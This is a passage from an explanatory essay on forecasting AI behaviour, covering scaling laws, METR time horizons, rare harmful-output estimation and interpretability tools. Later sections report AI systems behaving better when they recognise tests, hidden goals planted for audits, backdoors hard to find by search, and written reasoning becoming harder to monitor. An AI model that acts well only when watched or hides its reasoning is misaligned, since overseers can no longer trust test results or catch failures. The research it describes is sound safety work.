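Researchers were already arguing about whether such surprises were common. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which systems scored no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply, and they called these abilities emergent. If an ability appears this way, researchers cannot predict it from the results of smaller systems.

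Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. Someone who tracked accuracy on single tokens would have expected the improvement. Scoring explains only some of the jumps, since others remain when researchers change it.

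Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often task scores behave well. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether the scores followed a simple curve,

y = ae^(cx) + b

where y is the score, x measures how badly the system predicts text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to each task. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the other 28, scores fell as systems got better at predicting text, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a trend.

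The shape of the curve could also change with details of the experiment. Two research groups tested systems on Commonsense QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One group's scores changed direction, while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups used different network designs and numbers of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its systems covered too narrow a range of losses.

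Even the text on which researchers measure loss can change which systems seem to improve sooner. Lourie and colleagues compared systems trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The systems trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner on a question-answering test when the researchers measured loss on C4, but later when they measured it on computer code.

The 39% figure counts tasks whose scores fit a simple curve, so it does not measure how often forecasts came true. The systems had at most about seven billion parameters, and some of the irregular tasks may have been too hard for systems that small to show a trend. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods could make task scores easier to predict.

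A later finding explains part of the trouble with these forecasts. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that systems trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, whatever their size or design. A developer who keeps the data fixed can therefore use a cheap system to learn about an expensive one with the same loss. But developers usually want to predict scores at a loss no system has reached yet, which also requires the relation between loss and score to follow a curve they can extend.

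### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures time horizons mostly on software tasks. It pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each AI system's chance of success at each task length, and the time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%. But length is only part of what makes a task hard. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, yet METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

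In March 2025 METR reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The leading system at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour. If growth continues at a steady rate, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start and D is the doubling time in months. For November 2026, 20 months later, a doubling time of seven months gives 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours. METR had noted that growth might have become faster in 2024. A doubling time of four months gives 2^(20/4), or 32 hours.

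The outcome was much closer to the second figure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public systems and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The forecast from the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of nearly four. Growth from 1 to 27 hours in 20 months means that the horizon doubled every 4.2 months on average.

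It would be a mistake to conclude that forecasters should always use the most recent rate. In January 2026 METR (2026) published new doubling times for three periods, and gave Claude Opus 4.5, released two months earlier, a horizon of 320 minutes. Extending each trend from there by one year gives very different results:

| Period of the fit | Doubling time | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
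| From 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

The first two are each wrong by a factor of about 1.4, one too high and the other too low, while the most recent trend is too high by a factor of more than three. A forecaster would have gone wrong by using the long-run rate in March 2025 or the latest rate ten months later, even though all the trend lines fitted the past reasonably well.

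These comparisons are rough because METR changed the tasks. In January 2026 it expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and removed or revised some of the old ones. As a result, the estimated horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days, mostly because of the change in tasks. By May the leading systems were finishing so many of the tasks that METR warned measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

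Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. These may well be harder for AI systems than older tasks of the same length. If horizons reached 27 hours by doubling every 3.6 months, they would have been about 2.7 hours one year earlier, half the horizon measured for Claude Opus 4.5 on the older tasks.

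The human times are another source of error. In January METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

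The reason is that a shared error cancels. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the time it takes the horizon to double stays the same. The relaxation time τ cancels out of Drude's Lorenz number in much the same way. The error in the human times cancels only if short and long tasks are off by the same factor. That would not hold if METR had given its longer tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

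Each doubling may also not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth could therefore mean only that systems were moving through an easier range.

### Horizons on real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark them. Real work is often messier. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That would put their time horizon on such work at a few hours at most, far below 27.

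The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap is even wider at higher reliability. In Naam's comparison at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam calculated the benchmark horizons from a combined index of test scores, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even a much smaller gap would matter to someone who took 27 hours as the length of job they could give an AI system.

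The trend may also differ outside software. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found faster progress on three measures, but those measures mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train systems on such problems by rewarding correct solutions, which is harder when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful.

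The time horizon forecast succeeded in a limited sense. Growth stayed exponential for 20 months past the original data, and someone who had guessed the right doubling time would have forecast scores on tasks like METR's quite well. But the same forecast would have been a poor guide to the length of research jobs OpenAI could leave to its agents.

### Rare outputs

Forecasts can also use a small test to predict failures across the much larger number of requests that a released system receives. Even a realistic test will usually miss the rarest failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get around this by measuring how close each test question comes to causing a failure.

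An AI system that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a particular question produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability, p. They estimate p for each test question, either by asking it many times or by reading off the probability that the system assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then convert it into a score,

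ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. For the ten highest scores in the test, they fit a straight line,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the fraction of questions that score above ψ, and a is negative. Extending the line gives the score of the riskiest question to expect among 10,000 or 100,000.

In this formula, −ln p for the riskiest question shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will produce a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

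Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives a mathematical justification for the straight line. It shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, whatever process produced them. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives this line.

For the main tests, an AI system wrote 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to obtain instructions for making it. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of these questions and compared them with the results for up to 90,000. For the overall chance of a harmful answer, they simulated up to 500,000. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores and extends it. These are the average errors on a logarithmic scale, converted into factors:

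| What they forecast | Gumbel line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the riskiest question produces the harmful answer | 50 | 250 |
| Share of questions above a danger threshold, from 1,000 test questions | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test questions | 20 | 300 |

The average error was large, a factor of 50, but the errors varied widely. Of the forecasts for the riskiest question, 72% were within a factor of ten, so the others must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and in absolute terms the average errors stayed below 0.02. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

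In a smaller test closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of the instructions. Their forecasts for the riskiest question were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. They also predicted whether a larger set of questions would contain one with an elicitation probability above 50%, and were right 75% of the time. That figure excludes substances for which the first 100 questions already contained such a question.

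All these forecasts concern more questions of the same kind. Jones and colleagues drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, and they acknowledge that real attackers adapt and users find new applications. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast risk on unseen questions. It uses 30% of a set of 7,725 questions to predict the rest, so its questions also come from the same source.

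The Gumbel line also assumes that the worst cases continue the pattern of the nearly worst ones. A hidden cue breaks this assumption. For the system trained on poisonous fish recipes, if no test question mentions fishing, the ten highest scores come from other causes, and the line through them carries no information about fishing. Extreme value theory applies to any mechanism, as long as the mechanism had a chance to appear in the sample.

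### Why scaling laws hold

No general theorem explains why loss follows a power law. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) notes that researchers still debate the origin of the power law, which leaves them unsure how far the loss will keep following it. The leading explanation is that it comes from power laws in the text.

Suppose text contains a great many patterns, from common spelling rules to obscure facts, and that learning the k-th most useful pattern lowers the loss by an amount proportional to k^(−(1+α)). A system that learns the most useful patterns first and has reached number n still has the others to learn. Together they are worth

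Σ k^(−(1+α)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−α)/α

so the remaining loss is a power law in the number of patterns learned. Language is full of suitable regularities. Under Zipf's law, for example, the most common word in a long text appears about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) sets out a chain of assumptions that leads from Zipf's law to a scaling law for loss.

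An argument like this makes a power law plausible, but α still has to be fitted, much as τ was for Drude. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead calculated the exponent from two properties of the text, for training runs limited by the amount of text. One is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). The other is how much easier the next token becomes to predict given more of the preceding text. The uncertainty that contexts longer than n tokens could still remove falls roughly as n^(−γ).

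In outline, the argument goes as follows. With D tokens of text, chance alone produces apparent connections of strength about D^(−1/2), so a system can learn only the connections that are stronger than this. They reach out to a distance n* at which

n*^(−β) = D^(−1/2), or n* = D^(1/2β)

A system that can use context only up to n* has a loss above the floor of about n*^(−γ), which means

L − E ∝ D^(−γ/2β)

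Both β and γ come from measurements of the text, before anyone trains a network. If β were 1 and γ were 0.3, for example, ten times as much text would cut the loss above the floor by 29%. Cagnetta and colleagues found that their predicted exponents closely matched those of networks in the style of GPT-2 and LLaMA, both for training on simple children's stories and for training on Wikipedia articles.

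*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes a rival theory, in which general features of the networks and their training fix the exponents, while the text and the design of the network change only the multipliers. One such feature is the softmax, a step that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. As a network assigns higher probabilities to correct predictions, the softmax makes each further correction smaller. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* derives an exponent of 1/3 from this effect, with no power law in the data.

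If a developer switches to text with different statistics, such as computer code, the exponent should change by an amount the developer can calculate in advance under the first theory, and stay the same under the second. The results on children's stories and Wikipedia favour the first, but two small collections of text are not enough to decide between the theories.

Like Sommerfeld's work on the Lorenz number, the calculation by Cagnetta and colleagues replaces a fitted number with one derived from quantities that can be measured separately. After Bloch's work and Landau's Fermi liquid theory, physicists knew why treating electrons as free works and could predict where it would fail. The calculation does not yet give researchers the same understanding of scaling laws, which still have two competing explanations and no agreed account of where the curves should end. The calculated exponents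 also cover only runs limited by data, whereas OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extended a curve based on the amount of computation.

A complete theory of loss would still leave most of the other forecasts unexplained. It would not show which of the 46 tasks should follow a smooth curve, since that depends on how better text prediction translates into correct answers on each task. It would also cover only part of how developers now build systems, because much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics came from rewarding systems for correct solutions after they had learned to predict text.

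Time horizons have the least theory behind them. The trend relates ability to date, so it depends on how fast companies add computing power, how quickly researchers find better methods and which skills developers choose to train. If spending on computing power stopped growing, the doubling time would probably lengthen, and a forecaster could not learn from past horizons when that will happen.

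## Does knowing an AI system's internals improve prediction?

Looking inside a network might help predict things about a system that already exists, such as which of its answers are wrong, how further training will change it, or how often it will do something dangerous. It can't fix the forecasts of time horizons, because those depend on how much companies will spend on computing power next year, which a network's internals don't reveal.

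Researchers have reason to trust an account of a system's internals when it correctly predicts behaviour in conditions nobody has observed yet. Explaining behaviour they have already seen is weaker evidence, because they can usually find some story that fits. The predictions also have to be better than those of a behavioural model built with the same data and effort. A team that spends three months tracing how a network handles medical questions could have spent that time writing and grading thousands of new ones, and might have learned more.

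A prediction can use an AI system's internals without relying on a mechanism. A researcher can record a network's activity as it answers a thousand questions, then fit a formula that uses this activity to predict which answers are wrong. The formula is still a curve fitted to data, with the network's activity as input instead of test scores. Like any fitted curve, it can fail outside the conditions under which it was fitted.

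### Predicting wrong answers

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) make the clearest direct comparison in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They changed questions in ways that should not have mattered, then tried to tell which answers from a small AI system, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were wrong.

One task was to complete sentences like "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a bag to", where the right ending is "Anna". Earlier research had found that networks can solve this by detecting whether the name that occurs only once came first or second and copying the name in that position.

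Huang and colleagues tested whether the system had used this method on a new sentence. They took the part of its internal activity on that sentence that encodes the position and inserted it while the system was processing an older sentence, one it had completed correctly. If that activity encoded "first", the system should now give the first name in the older sentence. When this worked with many older sentences, they predicted that the system's answer to the new one was right.

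They compared the transplant with two simpler methods. One used the probability that the system gave to its own answer. The other was a probe, a formula fitted to predict correctness from the system's internal activity at the last word of the prompt. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They cover six of the ten changes tested, with the best version of each method:

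| Change to the questions | System's own probability | Probe | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Different currency sign in price questions | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Different worked examples before factual questions | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Distracting text in exam questions | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Longer prompts in an instruction-following task | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
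| Reworded prompts in the same task | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The transplant did best on eight of the ten changes. Its lead was largest on the names and prices, where researchers knew the mechanism well. Its lead was small on the exam questions, which range from law to algebra and have little in common except their multiple-choice format. On unchanged exam questions, the system's own probability did slightly better than the transplant, at 0.810 against 0.785.

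This supports the view that a mechanism helps most outside the tested range. But the methods did not require equal effort, because somebody had to discover each mechanism first, and the transplant requires running the system many times for every question. The main comparison left out a behavioural method that takes similar effort, asking each question several times in different words and checking whether the answers agree.

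### Internal signals that mislead

In the same experiment, one internal explanation looked right but predicted badly. The probe scored 0.822 on familiar versions of the sentences about names. That result alone might have suggested that the system keeps track, at the last word, of whether it is about to answer correctly. When the researchers reworded the sentences, the probe's score fell to 0.444, which is no better than guessing.

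Huang and colleagues found that many internal features predicted whether the system would answer familiar questions correctly, but only a few still did after the questions changed. Those few were mostly features that the system used to produce its answer. The others had only correlated with correct answers under the old wording.

Even a feature that the system uses can be a poor predictor. Some activity in the early layers strongly affected the answer but carried little information about whether the answer was right, probably because the system gets that part of the calculation right even when it makes a mistake later. So a researcher can identify a real step in the mechanism and still predict badly if the failures happen at another step.

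Some explanations have no mechanism behind them. In 2009 neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because they had deliberately used a common analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn of the same problem in AI research. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. A random network is an obvious first alternative to test.

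### Predicting the effects of training

Researchers have also tried to use internals to predict side effects like emergent misalignment. Their main tool is the persona vector, a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. To find one for flattery, for example, they record the network's average activity while the system gives flattering answers and subtract its average activity while the system gives frank ones. Adding this vector to the network's activity makes the system more flattering.

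In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues trained two small systems on data that encouraged malice, flattery or invented facts. The further a system's activity moved along a trait's vector, the more of that trait it showed, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. These correlations are less impressive given that vectors for the wrong trait gave correlations from 0.34 to 0.86. The researchers also measured the movement after training, so the result is not a forecast.

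Chen's group came closer to a forecast by examining the data before training. They measured how far the example answers lay along a vector compared with the answers the system would have given. This difference also predicted how the trait would change. OpenAI's researchers found an internal feature associated with toxic characters that became more active in misaligned systems. In some mixtures of good and bad training data, its activity rose before the standard questions revealed any misalignment.

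A vector would be most useful if it stayed valid while a developer retrained the system. Lucas wanted economists to base their models on things that a new policy leaves unchanged, and persona vectors may be a modest example. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), they appear within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's initial training, and most of them can still steer the finished assistant. Later training reduces how strongly a trait shows but does not erase its vector. However, the study covers only four traits, and steering a system is different from predicting how it will behave without steering.

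A fair test would compare these vectors with a behavioural rule, such as the line that Mukherjee and colleagues fitted to rates of bad advice. Researchers would use both to predict the effect of the same new training sets before training on them. Few such comparisons have been published, so it is hard to say how much the vectors improve prediction.

### Estimating rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has tried to use models' internals to estimate the probability of outputs so rare that ordinary testing never produces them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) began with transformers of one, two and four layers. They fed these networks random strings of a given type, such as jumbled Python code, and asked how often a network would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next.

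The researchers ran about 4.3 billion examples of each of eight types of string through each network to find tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities using only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

One approach searches for strings that produce the token and then corrects for having looked in the right place. If p is a string's normal probability and q is its probability under the search, then

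P = average over searched strings of (p/q) × (1 if the token comes top, 0 if not)

Suppose a tenth of the strings from the search produce the token, and each of those is ten million times as common in the search as it is normally. The estimate is then 0.1/10,000,000, or one in 100 million.

The other approach can be used without finding a single example. It splits the network's final internal activity for each string into a part that favours the token and a part that contains everything else. It then assumes the two parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 strings give 4.3 billion artificial cases.

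Both approaches beat random sampling, but the search did better. The search uses the network's weights to decide which tokens to change, but nobody has to understand what the weights do. Wu and Hilton still doubted that searching would always work. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, yet anyone can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. A well-hidden backdoor in an AI system could be just as hard to find by searching.

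The ranking from 2024 also depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Before comparing them, they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) removed this adjustment. The searches then often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens, because they had found no examples.

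Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that approaches a rare event in steps. If one case in ten reaches the first threshold, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, six steps lead to an event with a probability of one in a million. The method searches possible states of internal activity in this way, so it does not have to find a real string. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat all the 2024 methods on the one- and four-layer networks and roughly tied with the best of them on the two-layer network.

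When underestimates counted much more than overestimates, the older method of combining parts did better because it tends to overestimate. That error might suit a company worried about a catastrophe, but not one that has to investigate every alarm. All these results concern a single output token from very small networks, not the long sequences of actions that make a large system dangerous.

### Forecasts without running the network

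The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) went further and estimated a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The networks were simple ones with random weights. The method starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes the neurons' average activity, its spread and the correlations between neurons. More accurate versions also track how far the activity departs from a bell curve. The kinetic theory of gases, which Drude borrowed, uses the same kind of calculation.

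For networks with two hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than random sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed versions began to do worse than sampling.

The method was especially good at rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 random samples would need, it had a typical error below 30% for events as rare as about one in 570,000. It remained more accurate than the alternatives down to probabilities close to one in 57 million. Random sampling does worse than guessing a probability of zero once an event is rarer than about one in 5,695.

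This is the strongest evidence that a network's weights can give better forecasts than its outputs, but it applies only to random networks. Training creates relationships between the weights, and the calculation does not yet account for them. Perhaps for this reason, the calculation was slightly less efficient than the usual method when Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate another. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with the Center to improve such estimates, calls the problem for trained networks "remarkably hard".

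The Alignment Research Center conjectures that a method based on a network's structure can always match random sampling, if it has enough information about how the network came to be. The Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ trials to produce it. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability from about three million samples and multiply the results.

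The example also shows how a wrong mechanism could be dangerous. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train a system until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is acceptably small. The Lucas critique applies here too, because training could lower the estimate without lowering the danger. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate when a system is trained against it, and nobody has built one for a large AI system.

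### Finding what tests miss

Knowledge of internals has been more immediately useful for discovering that a test result is misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, apparently because the system had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activity associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

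A forecast based on the test alone would have been far too optimistic. The 8% figure may also be inaccurate, because the subtraction removed only part of the system's recognition that it was being tested and may have changed the system in other ways. Checking the figure would require comparing it with behaviour in ordinary use, as OpenAI did for its simulated deployments. Those simulations also offer a behavioural solution to the problem of test recognition, since GPT-5.2 rarely recognised them as tests.

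A newer tool translates an AI system's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a system to describe a snapshot of its activity in words and another to reconstruct the snapshot from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the description is true. But the descriptions became more informative during training, and in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 they revealed cases where the system believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked such findings by other methods.

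In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned system, agents with these descriptions did better than agents without them. For an earlier contest among human teams, in 2025, Anthropic trained a system with a hidden goal. The team limited to ordinary conversation failed to find it, according to the research newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*. This result is harder to interpret because the successful teams could search the system's training data, which was one of the most effective techniques, as well as look inside the network. Both exercises also tested whether investigators could identify a problem, which is easier than forecasting how often it will occur.

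### The change of priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain neural networks fully, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating a network's activity into text was proving more tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

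Google DeepMind's team had made a similar decision a year earlier, as Nanda and colleagues explain. Both decisions fit the top-down argument that nobody will fully explain a large network piece by piece, though neither team concluded that it should stop studying its models' internals.

Lindsey also gives a reason why behavioural prediction may become harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude systems at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Levy and colleagues' forecaster for OLMo lost nearly half its score on repeated answers when it could not see the written reasoning. If systems reveal less of their thinking in writing, forecasters that rely on written reasoning will lose information, and internal activity will become relatively more useful.

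Some researchers remain optimistic about explaining AI systems in detail. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main function and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. This would be a large advance on 2023, when an OpenAI project could interpret about 1.7% of neurons. But knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't yet let us predict what billions of connections will do together. Similarly, physicists knew a great deal about individual electrons before they could explain why copper conducts.

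### Which partial facts might help

The exclusion principle is only a small part of the correct mechanism, but it repaired several of Drude's predictions without any account of what electrons hit. Drude's picture was far more complete but wrong, so adding detail to it would not have repaired any of them. A researcher may therefore not need to explain a whole network to improve a forecast, if one correct fact affects many predictions and it is clear how to use it.

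Whether a system thinks it is being tested is a promising internal fact to measure, because it could affect every forecast based on tests. Suppose a system never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves in 2% of other conversations. If it suspects a test in 40% of test conversations, the measured rate will be 1.2%. If it suspects one in only 5% of ordinary conversations, the rate after release should be 1.9%. A developer who could measure how often the system suspects a test could correct the forecast from 1.2% to 1.9% while knowing almost nothing else about the network.

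The correction works only if the system's suspicion is measured accurately and causes the good behaviour. If the system is just more suspicious in easy conversations, where it would have behaved well anyway, the corrected forecast could be worse than the original. The evidence so far comes from a few systems, mostly studied by the company that made them.

Persona vectors might similarly improve predictions of the effects of training, and knowing which conditions are independent might improve predictions of rare failures. Both have less support as forecasting tools for large systems. The exclusion principle applies to every electron in every metal, but researchers have to find a separate persona vector for each trait in each family of systems. Nobody knows how many traits they would need.
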